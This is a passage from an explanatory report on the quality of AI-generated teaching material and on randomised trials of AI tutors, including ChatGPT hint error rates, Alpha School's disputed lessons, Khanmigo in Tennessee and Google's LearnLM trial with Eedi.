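- Writing replacements for the 32 that fail takes 5.9 to 13.3 hours.

The total with ChatGPT is 6.9 to 14.4 hours, a saving of almost two thirds instead of 95%. This estimate is rough because the human figures include typing in the question but leave out the editors' checks, which nobody timed. Nearly all the remaining work comes from the errors, so reducing the error rate saves far more time than checking faster.

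### Taking the most common of ten answers

Pardos and Bhandari tried to do this with self-consistency. They had ChatGPT answer each question ten times and kept the most common final answer, breaking ties at random. Errors fell to 0% in elementary algebra, 2% in intermediate and college algebra, and 13% in statistics.

The vote works when the model is right more often than it makes any one particular mistake. Take the hardest case, where all the wrong responses give the same wrong answer. If each response is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the right answer wins the vote with this probability:

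P = Σ C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*) + ½ × C(10, 5) × *p*⁵ × (1 − *p*)⁵

The sum covers *k* = 6 to 10, the cases where right answers have a majority, and the last term is half of the five-all ties. With *p* = 0.7, the probability is 0.90, so voting cuts the error rate from 30% to 10%. With *p* = 0.3, voting lowers accuracy from 30% to 10%, because it makes the model's most common mistake more likely to be the final answer. In practice wrong answers often differ, which helps a lot because three matching right answers beat seven different wrong ones. The remaining 13% error rate in statistics is probably due to ChatGPT repeating the same mistake on some questions.

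Voting also requires final answers that software can compare. Two good explanations of photosynthesis may have almost no sentences in common, so software can't count matching answers. Even in algebra, voting checks only the final answer. It worked well as a check on the hints here because wrong answers and wrong working always occurred together, but a model can also reach the right answer through a bad explanation.

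The researchers' conclusion that algebra was ready for fully automatic content went further than their evidence. They knew the voted error rate only because people had judged all ten responses to every question. The 0% in elementary algebra comes from about two dozen questions, too few to rule out a true error rate of several percent. No learner saw hints chosen by the vote.

ChatGPT 3.5 is now nearly four years old, and leading models make very few mistakes in school mathematics, so a 32% error rate in algebra is no longer a sound basis for planning. Even with newer models, developers still have to decide what form the help should take. ChatGPT supplied one complete solution, while a scaffold leaves the student to work out the next step. The experiment found no clear difference between the two on an immediate test, which should favor a worked solution that students have just read.

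### Teachers and a question generator

Most developers will not publish raw output, so the time a person needs to turn it into something usable matters more than the time a model takes to produce it. Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TutorCraftEase*, measured this with an authoring tool for OATutor, built on GPT-4o. A teacher selects a passage in an online textbook, and the tool splits the job of writing a question into smaller tasks:

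1. Summarise the passage in at most five words, as a title.
2. Summarise it again in at most 30 words, as the body of the question.
3. Write a question and answer for each step of the solution.
4. Write hints and scaffolds for each step, using the passage and the answer from the earlier tasks.

The finished tool sends all of this in one combined prompt to save time. About 9% of one-click requests still came back in a form the software could not read. The teacher can edit any part of the output, or change the difficulty or question type and generate it again.

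Thirty-six physics teachers in China each wrote three questions with this tool, three in OATutor's usual spreadsheet, and three with a basic toolbox that could summarise text and suggest questions but left the teacher to assemble the result. Three veteran teachers then rated 90 of the questions without knowing which tool produced them.

| Tool | Average time per question | Veterans' blind rating (1 to 5) | Authors' own rating (1 to 7) |
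|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | 534 seconds | 2.58 | 3.83 |
| Basic toolbox | 434 seconds | 2.55 | 4.67 |
| TutorCraftEase | 340 seconds | 2.57 | 5.00 |

TutorCraftEase saved teachers 36% of the time, and the questions came with more hints and scaffolds. The blind ratings were practically identical. Kang and colleagues describe them as between middle and high, but all three sets fell slightly below 3, the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale. Teachers wrote questions of their usual quality faster, though on this evidence that quality was not very high under time pressure. Kang and colleagues' own ratings favoured TutorCraftEase, but not by enough to rule out chance.

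The 340 seconds include any reading and editing the teachers chose to do, but not the veterans' review. That took each veteran about an hour for 90 questions, or 40 seconds per question, which is close to the 37.6 seconds for a ChatGPT hint. The ratings cover overall quality, not how many questions contained a mistake. Nine of the 36 teachers were disappointed with the generated questions, citing problems that included factual errors and questions outside the topic. One pointed out that a teacher writing problems about gravity would choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and the tool did not.

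The saving is smaller than the two thirds that Dass and colleagues measured for skill descriptions at Georgia Tech, in a comparison that also counted experts' corrections. Some of the difference must come from the task, since a physics question is already quick to write. A few teachers doubted that TutorCraftEase had reduced their mental effort. They felt they had become reviewers instead of authors and had to make sense of questions they would not have written. Even so, 22 of the 36 teachers ranked it first.

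Other projects also divide the work and add an automatic check. Aila, an assistant for teachers from England's Oak National Academy, builds a lesson plan one step at a time and retrieves passages from existing lessons. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *How can we drive up quality standards in AI-generated teaching resources?*, Aila's developers built a second AI tool to judge its output and used it to improve multiple-choice quizzes. Because the retrieved lessons are hand-built, Aila reuses such material as well as replacing some of it.

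Nie, Brunskill and colleagues had a model criticise and revise its own exam questions several times, then tried the questions on students in 91 classes (*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams*). Students' answers can expose a question that looks fine to an expert but fails to separate those who understand the material from those who don't. Trials with students are also the expensive part of test development, as NAEP's costs showed.

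### Finding 200 bad questions among 10,000

Suppose a developer generates 10,000 questions and about 200 of them (2%) are faulty. Because nobody knows which ones, a reviewer has to read all 10,000 to find them all. At 37.6 seconds each, this takes 104 hours, or 31 minutes for every faulty question found. The reviewer's attention also drifts when 49 out of 50 questions are fine. If the reviewer misses one fault in ten, about 20 faulty questions remain.

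Reading a random sample takes much less time, but it only estimates the error rate. A sample of 500 takes just over five hours and should contain about ten faulty questions. The developer then knows that the error rate is probably between 1% and 3%, which may be enough to accept or reject the whole batch. If the developer accepts it, about 190 faulty questions remain among the 9,500 that nobody has read.

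An automatic checker can narrow the search. Suppose it flags 90% of the faulty questions and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

A person now has 670 questions to read, which takes seven hours. Almost three quarters of them are fine, but the reviewer still saves a great deal of time. Fixing the 180 faulty ones means that a student who answers 50 questions a day gets one faulty question every ten school days instead of about one a day.

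The 90% figure is the weak point. To measure it, the developer needs questions that people have already marked as faulty or sound. To find just 50 faulty ones in this batch, somebody would have to read about 2,500 questions, which would take another 26 hours. If the developer skips this step, the 20 missed questions could as easily be 100, especially when the same model writes and checks the questions.

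Thirty-seven seconds is also a low estimate of the checking time for most subjects. A checker can look up the one right answer for a mathematics hint, but has to judge whether a history passage is accurate, suits the age group and supports the questions that follow it.

### Alpha School's lessons

Alpha charges up to $75,000 a year. Arshad (2026) reports in *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha's two-hour AI school day* that its students do about two hours of academic work a day on a platform called TimeBack, and that the adults in the room, called guides, do not plan lessons or grade homework. In an ordinary school, a teacher who notices a bad question can skip it or explain it. Alpha's guides have a different job, so more depends on checking lessons before they go live.

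*Incept*, a marketing account by AE Studio, a contractor that built lessons for Alpha, reports that 595 lessons were made in six months. The software discarded 93.5% of the questions it generated, and people refined the rest. At the end, 94% of the content passed the quality checks.

With that rejection rate, the system has to generate about 15 questions for each one it keeps, or 154,000 for a bank of 10,000. A model can do this cheaply, but a person would need about 1,600 hours to read them all, so software has to do most of the filtering. The high rejection rate suggests strict filters, but it is little help in judging how many mistakes got through. The 6% of final content that still failed is a better measure of that. It is three times the rate in the example above, although AE Studio's checks may count faults much milder than a wrong answer.

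Trilogy, a software company founded by Alpha's principal, Joe Liemandt, gives newer figures for its question generators in its release notes, *Last week in TI* (2026). In April 2026, its fine-tuned models passed 95% to 98% of the company's checks. Tailoring social studies questions to a student's interests lowered the pass rate by two or three points, which could double the number of failures. Tailoring also multiplies the number of versions that somebody has to check.

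In February 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published a much less flattering account, *Students Are Being Treated Like Guinea Pigs*, drawing on internal company documents and former employees. It reported that Alpha's AI was producing faulty lesson plans, which sometimes did "more harm than good" according to the company's own documents, and that Alpha had copied material from other online courses without permission to train its AI. In WBUR's *Investigation finds faulty lesson plans and unhappy students* (2026), a radio interview with the reporter, the faults included badly constructed lessons and multiple-choice questions that made no logical sense. *AI School Praised by Education Secretary McMahon* (Walker, 2026) reported that one internal assessment called the accuracy of the AI's content "a concern".

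An Alpha spokesperson rejected the report in a statement to WBUR, saying the company "strongly disputes the inaccurate and misleading claims" about its technology platform, its handling of student privacy and its approach to AI learning tools. The statement said Alpha is committed to "ethical, research-backed education" and to high standards of data protection and student well-being. Spokesperson Anna Davlantes responded to the reports of faulty lessons in Scientific American's *Alpha School wants AI to teach a billion kids. Should it?* (August 2026), saying that the company's learning scientists spend their days "poking holes in everything constantly" to find improvements.

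The two accounts may be partly compatible, since a company that constantly looks for faults will produce internal documents full of them, and some may describe lessons that staff later repaired or withdrew. Still, the harshest phrase in the story comes from Alpha's own documents, so it is hard to dismiss as an outsider's misunderstanding. The denial is broad and does not address the individual examples. "Sometimes" could describe a platform with one bad lesson in 20 or one in 500, so it does not establish an error rate.

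Privacy International's *AI school generates harmful lesson plans*, a short summary of the 404 Media story, adds the accusation that Alpha used AI to judge whether AI-generated material was suitable. Nearly everyone who generates questions in bulk does this, including Oak, and the arithmetic above shows why. The practice becomes a problem when nobody compares the AI's judgments with human judgments.

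NEPC's *The Broken Record*, a critic's blog post about the story, lists IXL and Khan Academy among the sources Alpha allegedly copied. Both are large collections of lessons and exercises that people spent years building, so if the report is right, Alpha still depended on material that others had built by hand. IXL closed Alpha's account in July 2025 for violating its terms of service, according to a statement to WIRED that Underwood (2025) quotes in *Five Stories Buried in WIRED's Bombshell Alpha School Investigation*. The quoted statement does not specify which terms, so it neither confirms nor rules out copying.

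### Why the school's test scores do not settle it

Alpha's test results, which both supporters and critics cite, are very weak evidence about the quality of its generated lessons. Alpha has used outside products, including IXL, for much of its teaching. A student's mathematics score could reflect IXL's exercises, a generated lesson, a persuasive guide or the prizes that Alpha offers for good results.

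Only 42% of students met Alpha's goal of learning twice as fast in both mathematics and reading, according to a New York Times review of the network's data cited by Arshad. About half of the students from kindergarten to eighth grade missed the mathematics goal, and roughly one in five missed the reading goal. Among students who started in the lower half nationally in mathematics, only 37% met the mathematics goal.

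A student can miss the goal without learning slowly, though this result does look bad beside Alpha's advertising. Piper (2026) explains the measure in *Why parents love a school with bogus numbers*. The expected gain on MAP Growth, a standardised test, is the median gain for students at the same grade and level. If that is 7 points, Alpha counts 14 points as "2x" growth. A child who gains 13 points has made 86% more progress than expected but still misses the goal.

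For older students, the measure can go wrong in the other direction. A ninth-grader who already reads better than 90% of her peers is expected to gain only 0.23 points from autumn to spring. If she gains 2 points, which is within the test's normal random variation, her growth is almost nine times the expected amount. A few such students can greatly inflate a group's average.

Families who can pay Alpha's fees also differ from most others. Andrew McEachin, a researcher at ETS who helped develop the MAP tests, told Scientific American that the strong scores may reflect who attends the school more than what happens there. Charter schools avoid part of this problem because they are publicly funded and free to attend. Churchill (2026), in *Texas' Education Board Raised Questions About an AI Learning Tool*, found at least two charter schools where students using Alpha's program scored far lower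 on state tests than the company's leaders had projected. At one in Austin, 21% of students passed. These results are a warning for the public schools now trying the software, but the students may have started well behind, and the pass rate doesn't show whether the cause was faulty lessons, too little help or a poor fit with the state's curriculum.

Testing the lessons directly would take fairly little work. Teachers could review the ones that students used, mixed with lessons from established publishers, and record every error without knowing which lessons came from which source. At ten minutes per lesson, reviewing all 595 that AE Studio describes would take about 100 hours.

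## Two classroom trials: GPT Tutor in Turkey and Khanmigo in Tennessee

Alpha's test scores depend on who enrols as well as on what the software does. A randomised trial avoids this problem because chance determines which students get the software. Researchers have run several such trials on tutors that combine a general model with a prompt, including one in Turkish high-school classes and another, lasting two years, in Tennessee middle schools.

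### Higher practice scores, lower exam scores

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), which the journal PNAS published in 2025, describes the Turkish trial. Nearly a thousand students in grades 9 to 11 took part during the 2023–24 school year. After a lesson from their teacher, they worked through practice problems and then took an exam without AI.

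One group practised without AI. A second had GPT Base, which ran on GPT-4 and behaved much like ChatGPT, so it would give students the answer. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a much more detailed prompt. For each problem, the prompt included a solution written by teachers, common student mistakes, and advice on hints. It also included instructions to help in small steps without giving away the whole solution.

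| Group | Practice score, compared with no AI | Exam score, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative changes, so if the group without AI averaged 60 out of 100 on the exam, a score 17% lower would be about 50. The practice problems must have been hard, because one score can only be 127% higher than another if the lower score is below about 44%.

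A developer who looked only at practice scores would have thought both chatbots were a great success. Bastani and colleagues attribute the exam results to students using GPT Base as a "crutch" and doing less of the thinking themselves.

GPT Base was also wrong about half the time. It used a faulty method on 42% of the problems and made arithmetic mistakes on 8%, so some students may have learned bad methods as well as skipped the work. Current models make few such mistakes in school mathematics, but copying from them is more rewarding, so it is hard to guess whether a plain chatbot would do more or less damage today.

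### What the Turkish trial could not separate

GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways at once. It had material that people had written for each problem, and it had instructions about how to teach. Separating their effects would have taken four versions of the chatbot, and the trial had two of them:

| | No teaching instructions | Told to give hints and withhold the solution |
|---|---|---|
| No material on each problem | GPT Base | Not tested |
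| Solutions, common mistakes and advice on hints | Not tested | GPT Tutor |

The instructions may have protected students by making them do more of the work, but the solutions may have mattered just as much, because a model that is wrong half the time will often give hints that point to a wrong method.

One set of instructions can serve every problem in a course, but somebody has to prepare the solution and a list of common mistakes for each problem. At ten minutes each, 1,000 problems would take about 167 hours. A current model could probably write most of the solutions, but the mistakes that students in a particular school tend to make are harder to generate. A developer who copies only the instruction to withhold answers is using a version the trial didn't test.

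Even the full package did not raise exam scores above those of students without AI. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest once they realised GPT Tutor would not give them the answers. The Tennessee trial produced much more detailed records of how students used this kind of tutor.

### Two years of Khanmigo

Khan Academy, an American non-profit, has a large library of hand-built mathematics exercises and videos. In 2023 it added Khanmigo, a chat tutor that runs on OpenAI's models. When students ask for help, Khanmigo responds with hints and questions. The number of school students using it rose from 40,000 in 2023–24 to 700,000 in 2024–25, according to K-12 Dive.

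*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, from 2024 to 2026. The students were behind in mathematics and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly picked one or two of the three grades to spend that session on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades continued their usual remedial work. Khan Academy used each student's latest MAP score to choose exercises at the right level.

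Over the two years, students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 standard deviations a year more than the others. The extra gain was 0.02 in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 in the second. A gain of 0.06 to 0.08 would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd or 53rd. Students practised for about half as long in the first year as in the second (5.7 hours against 10.8), but the difference between the two years' gains could still be due to chance.

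This is a good return for about $15 per student per year. Intensive human tutoring produces gains of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations but costs several thousand dollars.

### How much of the gain came from the AI

The trial had no group that used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so its results cannot separate the effect of one from the effect of the other. It compared Khan Academy plus Khanmigo with a mixture of worksheets, small-group teaching and other mathematics software. In 14 of the 18 schools, the comparison grades used such software, most often Waggle, for at least some of their sessions.

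To judge what the AI added, Oreopoulos and Low turned to an earlier study of Khan Academy without it. That study found a gain of 0.0047 standard deviations per hour of practice on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that were best at turning practice into mastered skills. For the 10.8 hours that students practised in the second year, those rates predict:

10.8 × 0.0047 ≈ 0.05

10.8 × 0.0086 ≈ 0.09

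The actual gain of 0.08 lies between them, so practice alone could explain all of it, without any effect from the AI tutor, as Oreopoulos and Low note.

But the data do not rule out a contribution from the AI either. If the lower rate applies to these students, about 0.03 of the gain could be due to the AI. It might apply, because the earlier study found smaller returns for weaker students, and everyone in this trial was behind. On the other hand, the sessions were supervised and well organised, which probably made the practice more effective than usual. The trial's estimate has a margin of error of ±0.08, so it is much too imprecise to settle the matter.

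The Khanmigo trial cannot measure how much the tutor added, though the records of its use suggest that it was not much. Barshay's (2026) statement in *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either* that the tutor "didn't add anything" is therefore slightly too strong.

### Most mistakes passed without a message

Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages from the second year with the exercises the students were doing at the time. Of these students, 96% sent Khanmigo at least one message. The median student used it on a third of practice days and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Clicking a suggested prompt on the screen counted as sending a message, so these figures include very light use.

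| Type of message | Share |
|---|---|
| Short answer to one of Khanmigo's questions | 39.4% |
| Click on a suggested prompt | 24.2% |
| Mathematical question or step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| "idk", a yes or no, or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
| Off topic, such as asking for a joke or a rap | 9.3% |

The short answers may come from students who were making no effort, but Khanmigo asks questions like "What are the side lengths?", to which "10, 6" is a perfectly good reply. It is clearer that students seldom started a mathematical discussion themselves. One told Khanmigo to just give the answer, saying there was no point in redoing a question already marked wrong. Redoing it would not have changed the score on that exercise.

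Among students still in the remedial programme, Khanmigo use stayed flat at about 2.6 conversations a week through the second year, while practice time rose from 42 to 48 minutes. Barshay reports that students largely stopped using Khanmigo when it refused to give answers. Some surely did, but these figures look more like steady, light use than a mass departure.

Light use makes a tutor's effect very hard to detect. Suppose a tutor would raise scores by 0.10 standard deviations if students used it after every mistake, and the benefit is proportional to use. At 17% use, the gain shrinks to 0.017. A simple trial with an 80% chance of detecting an effect of *d* standard deviations needs this many students in each group:

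*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

For an effect of 0.10, *n* is about 1,570, and for 0.017 it is about 54,000. Using earlier test scores can lower both numbers, while assigning whole grade levels instead of individual students raises them. A developer whose tutor gets this little use may never find out whether its explanations are good.

Students also made little use of an AI reading tutor in two American districts. According to LA School Report, use averaged about two minutes per week in one district and five in the other, when the plan was two 30-minute sessions. Robinson, one of the researchers, told Chalkbeat that they "never really got close enough to the dosage needed to find out" whether the tutor worked (*Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*, 2026).

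### Khan's reply

Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, praised the trial and accepted its findings about low use. But in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he argues that the number to remember is 0.14 standard deviations, the estimated gain for a student who took part for the whole second year. He points out that most of the comparison grades had other software, so the trial measured an advantage over competing products.

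His second point is right. The 0.14 figure is legitimate too, though Khan describes it as the result for students who stayed in the remedial programme all year, and the researchers did not calculate it that way. Students left the programme when their scores improved, so comparing only those who stayed would have left out some of the biggest successes. Instead, Oreopoulos and Low kept everyone in the main estimate and divided it by the average share of the year that students spent in the programme, roughly 60%:

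0.084 / 0.6 = 0.14

The 0.14 estimate assumes that students got no benefit from Khan Academy after they left. If they kept some benefit, 0.14 is too high. Khan suggests that the true figure could be even higher, because the students who left might have gone on improving quickly, but nobody can check that from the data. The 0.14 also covers the exercises and the tutor together, so it is no better as evidence about Khanmigo than the 0.08.

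### Bringing the tutor in after a mistake

For most of the trial, students had to click an icon or a suggested prompt to start a conversation. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically shortly after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students messaged Khanmigo, either after mistakes or at other times.

Khan Academy's redesign for its partner districts this school year goes further. As Barshay describes it, Khanmigo now offers little more than a hint and some encouragement if a student asks for help before trying a problem. After a wrong answer, it appears automatically and works through the problem with the student. Khan also plans to count an answer corrected with Khanmigo's help as one of five correct answers, which addresses the complaint that there is no point in redoing a question. The change could also encourage careless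 first attempts, since a corrected answer would earn the same credit as one that was right the first time.

The best evidence for stepping in after mistakes comes from the same county. In March 2026, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues tested NUMI, a practice platform they had built for the trial, on more than 6,000 middle-school students. Unlike the Khanmigo trial, this one compared students who had an AI tutor with students who used the same platform without it. The researchers also randomly chose which students had to get three questions right in a row before moving on, which they call the mastery rule. After a mistake, students without AI could read a worked solution, while the AI tutor took the others through the problem in steps.

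Students with the tutor worked more slowly and finished about one fewer question in the first exercise, but after a mistake they were more likely to get their next attempt right. On a test a week later, students who had both the tutor and the mastery rule scored about 3 percentage points higher on the easiest material they had practised than students who had only the rule. The students with both did no better on equivalent material they had not practised or, according to FutureEd's *Students Slow Down, Learn More With an AI Tutor*, on harder problems.

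The 3-point difference was marginally significant, and it is the most favourable of several comparisons, so it could easily be due to chance. It was also measured after a single class period of practice. Still, this is one of the few results in which a language-model tutor has done better than nearly identical software without one.

The mastery rule alone did not produce a clear gain. It made students almost 29 percentage points more likely to reach three correct answers in a row. But in the first exercise they attempted 4.6 more questions on average and got only 1.2 more right, which suggests that many reached the target by persistence or guessing. As in Turkey, the practice results looked much better than the results on the later test.

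### Lower grades at a university where few students used the tutor

In October 2026, Liu, Sweet and colleagues reported a worse result from the University of Maryland in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. The tutor used GPT-4o and retrieved passages from materials that each instructor had chosen. Barshay (2026) explains in *Same researcher, opposite results* that the provost wanted evidence before offering the tutor to all 40,000 students. In autumn 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors to add it to their courses, which had 2,379 students in total.

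Final grades were 0.29 standard deviations lower in courses with the tutor, and 0.37 lower when the researchers compared only sections of the same course. Participation in online course activities, such as quizzes and discussions, fell by 0.90 standard deviations. The estimated drop in grades was more than twice as large for students whose parents had not been to university.

Taken at face value, this is alarming. But Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points to a figure in the paper that makes it hard to believe: only about 15% of the students who had access ever used the tutor, and about 40% of those had just one session. If the tutor lowered grades only by harming the students who used it, their average loss must have been:

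0.29 / 0.15 ≈ 1.9 standard deviations

That would take an average student down to roughly the bottom 3%. The same sum for participation gives six standard deviations, which is absurd.

So if the effect is real, most of it must have reached students who never opened the tutor. Instructors may have changed how they taught once their course had a tutor, or students may have taken it as permission to use other chatbots. The effect could also easily be due to chance. Instructors set the grades and the online activities, and with only 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders or course pages with little activity could shift the average considerably. The trial is too weak to conclude that the tutor harmed learning, and it offers no sign that the tutor helped.

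In the records of student requests, about 74% sought information, explanations or solutions, 11% concerned practice or test preparation, and only 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work. The software had a tutoring mode that guided students towards an answer, but the default mode gave them the answer, and only two instructors ended the term with the tutoring mode on. Developers who leave a tutoring mode off by default can expect very few people to use it, even if it is good.

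Liu also led a study of Goblins, a mathematics practice site with an AI tutor, among 6,000 middle-school students in Arizona. The half who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all. The study was not randomized, so the heavier users may have been more interested in mathematics to begin with. Barshay suggests that use was relatively wide because teachers chose the problems and students could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher. Even so, only 6% used Goblins for half an hour a week.

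### Trials in which students did learn more

Some randomised trials have found clear gains. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025) compared a purpose-built tutor with a well-taught active-learning class in a Harvard physics course. Students learned roughly twice as much with the tutor, according to a test taken immediately afterwards. The trial covered two lessons. The tutor sessions were scheduled and supervised over Zoom, according to KQED, so students had no chance to ignore the tutor.

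Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, gave 334 university students a text to study for an exam and paid them for good results. Those with an AI tutor scored 0.23 standard deviations higher than those with only the text. Students who could use the tutor from the start did better than students who had to read on their own first, which is evidence against the view that restricting access is always safer. But these students knew they would be tested and paid for doing well, so they had a strong reason to use the tutor to understand the material, while a 14-year-old with a page of practice problems may only want to finish it.

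Both trials were much shorter than a school year and gave students a set time or a strong incentive to study. In Google's LearnLM trial in British schools, where human tutors checked the model's messages, a conversation began after a wrong answer without the student having to start it.

### The design work around the conversation

Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the main obstacle is getting students to use the tutor. This fits Tennessee, but students also have to be able to solve later problems without help. The Turkish students had a tutor that more than doubled their practice scores, yet they learned no more than students without AI. In the reading study, adding people to encourage the children also increased use without raising achievement, and Stanford SCALE's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?* reports the same pattern.

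Older tutoring systems handled part of this automatically. In an example-tracing tutor, a student who types a common wrong answer sees the message written for it, without having to notice the mistake, decide to ask about it and put the question into words. A chat window beside an exercise gives much better explanations than those messages, but it leaves all three steps to the student, and struggling students are the least likely to take them. Khan Academy's redesign brings back the unprompted help that hand-built tutors gave.

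A developer who adds a chat tutor to existing exercises therefore still has to decide when the tutor should appear, how much it may reveal before the student's first attempt, what the student must do alone afterwards, and whether correcting a mistake earns credit. General models come with no tested answers to these questions, and the answers probably differ between a remedial class and a university course.

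A developer can check them without a two-year trial by recording how often a mistake leads to an exchange with the tutor, and whether the student then gets a similar problem right with the tutor switched off. A short test a week or more later is better still. The comparison group should have the same exercises without the chat, or the developer will credit the AI with the effect of the practice.

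In August, Oreopoulos (2026) registered a longer test of this kind, a yearlong trial of NUMI described in *AI Tutoring After Mistakes*. Both groups will use the same platform and must answer three questions in a row correctly. Students will take follow-up checks three to five school weeks after practising, as well as the district's usual MAP tests.

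## LearnLM and TeachLM: collecting teaching data again

GPT Tutor and Khanmigo ran on general models that followed teaching instructions in a prompt. Some developers have decided that instructions are not enough and gone back to collecting examples of people teaching. Google did this for LearnLM, a version of its Gemini model for tutoring. Polygence, an American company that pairs high-school students with research mentors, did it for TeachLM.

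Both companies were trying to undo a habit that general models acquire after pre-training, when laboratories train them to act as assistants. According to *TeachLM* (Perczel, Chow and Demszky, 2025), the examples for this stage come from people whose instructions favour complete answers in as few turns as possible. A good tutor often does the opposite. If a student asks for the area of a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 4, an assistant answers 12, but a tutor might ask how the triangle compares with a 6-by-4 rectangle and wait for the student to reply.

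Polygence first tried to fix this with prompts. In early 2024 it built a project tutor called PolyPilot on GPT-4 and collected detailed feedback from more than 70 users. Each new situation seemed to need another instruction, and the model was unreliable even at simple tasks such as avoiding long blocks of text. Newer models and retrieved examples of good tutoring did not help enough, and by early 2025 the company had given up on the approach. Those models are now old. Also, two of the paper's three authors founded Polygence, which holds the kind of data they recommend.

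### Instructions, examples and rewards

A teacher can rewrite a prompt in a minute, but it covers only what somebody has managed to put into words.

To fine-tune a model, the developer supplies transcripts of teaching, and the model learns to predict the tutor's words. It can pick up habits, both good and bad, that nobody has written down.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies and a scorer gives each one a number called the reward. Training then makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scorer can be a formula, a person or another model. Nobody has to write a perfect reply, but the developer needs a reward that rises only when the teaching improves.

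### How Google trained LearnLM

Google's first version, in May 2024, used fine-tuning on a mixture of human-written and generated conversations. Perczel and colleagues report that conversations in which paid contractors pretended to be students were too noisy to train on. Google also heard from schools and companies that wanted different, sometimes contradictory, things from a tutor. So Google's LearnLM Team (2024), in *LearnLM*, switched to training the model to follow whatever teaching instructions a developer gives it:

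1. Each example conversation starts with an instruction describing the teaching in it, such as not giving away the answer. Vague instructions do harm here, because the model learns to ignore text that does not help it predict the tutor's next words.
2. Raters label replies from the model by how well they follow the instruction.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those labels.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts LearnLM to score well with the reward model.

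The team found that reinforcement learning worked much better than training on the example conversations alone, because the ratings captured small differences in how well replies followed their instructions late in long conversations.

Google mixed this material into Gemini's general training instead of adding it at the end. This should help prevent the loss of factual accuracy and reasoning that Adak and colleagues noted in some models trained on tutoring dialogues. The team's account of the training does not give the number of conversations or ratings, so outsiders cannot estimate how much hand-built material LearnLM required.

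### What experts preferred, and what students might

To test LearnLM, the team wrote 49 scenarios, each with a subject, a learning goal and a type of student. An expert with tutoring experience played the student, first with one model and then with another, without knowing which was which. About three other experts then read both transcripts and marked their preference on a seven-point scale. The study produced 2,360 conversations and 10,192 assessments.

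The average preference for LearnLM was 31% over GPT-4o, 13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro and 11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These percentages measure the strength of the preference, not the share of comparisons LearnLM won. The comparison with Gemini 1.5 Pro is the most useful because LearnLM was Gemini 1.5 Pro plus the teaching data. The data helped only modestly, and the experts who had played the students had no clear preference between the two models.

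Google then merged LearnLM's training into its main models and ran a larger comparison, *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). Excluding ties, experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to its rivals from OpenAI and Anthropic in 73% of match-ups. The people playing students were again less impressed, rating Gemini level with ChatGPT-4o for helping them reach their goals. One wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was a poor tutor.

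This second comparison did not include a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the teaching data, so it cannot show whether Gemini's lead came from that data or from a better underlying model. Gemini also did not lead in every part of tutoring. On a Khan Academy test of whether models detect students' mistakes, it was correct on 80.1% of the wrong answers, compared with 80.7% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

LearnLM's abilities are now part of Gemini. In *TEAS* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 2.5 out of 3 for Socratic style (teaching by asking questions), while OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B scored 1.0. But the test had only five questions, and a much smaller model that based its answers on supplied material scored 2.2.

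### The Eedi trial

Experts' opinions of a transcript are only indirect evidence of what students learn. In May and June 2025 the LearnLM Team tested the model in five British secondary schools with Eedi, a mathematics platform. Their report, *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), covers 165 students aged 13 to 15.

Eedi's staff have matched every wrong option in its more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions to a particular misconception. When a student chose a wrong answer, LearnLM's prompt included the question, the student's answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, so the model started each conversation with a diagnosis that people had prepared by hand.

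The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to get a pre-written hint after a mistake and 74 to chat with a tutor instead. For each chat, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM under a human tutor's supervision. The supervisor read every LearnLM draft and could approve, edit or replace it before the student saw anything.

| After a mistake, share of students who | Pre-written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM, supervised |
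|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the next try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question on the next topic right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Both kinds of tutoring clearly beat the hints at correcting the immediate mistake. The most interesting result is LearnLM's 5.5-point lead on the next topic, because students answered that question without help. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to +12.4 points, so the lead is promising but could be due to chance. The next topic usually came soon afterwards, and the trial did not test what students remembered weeks later.

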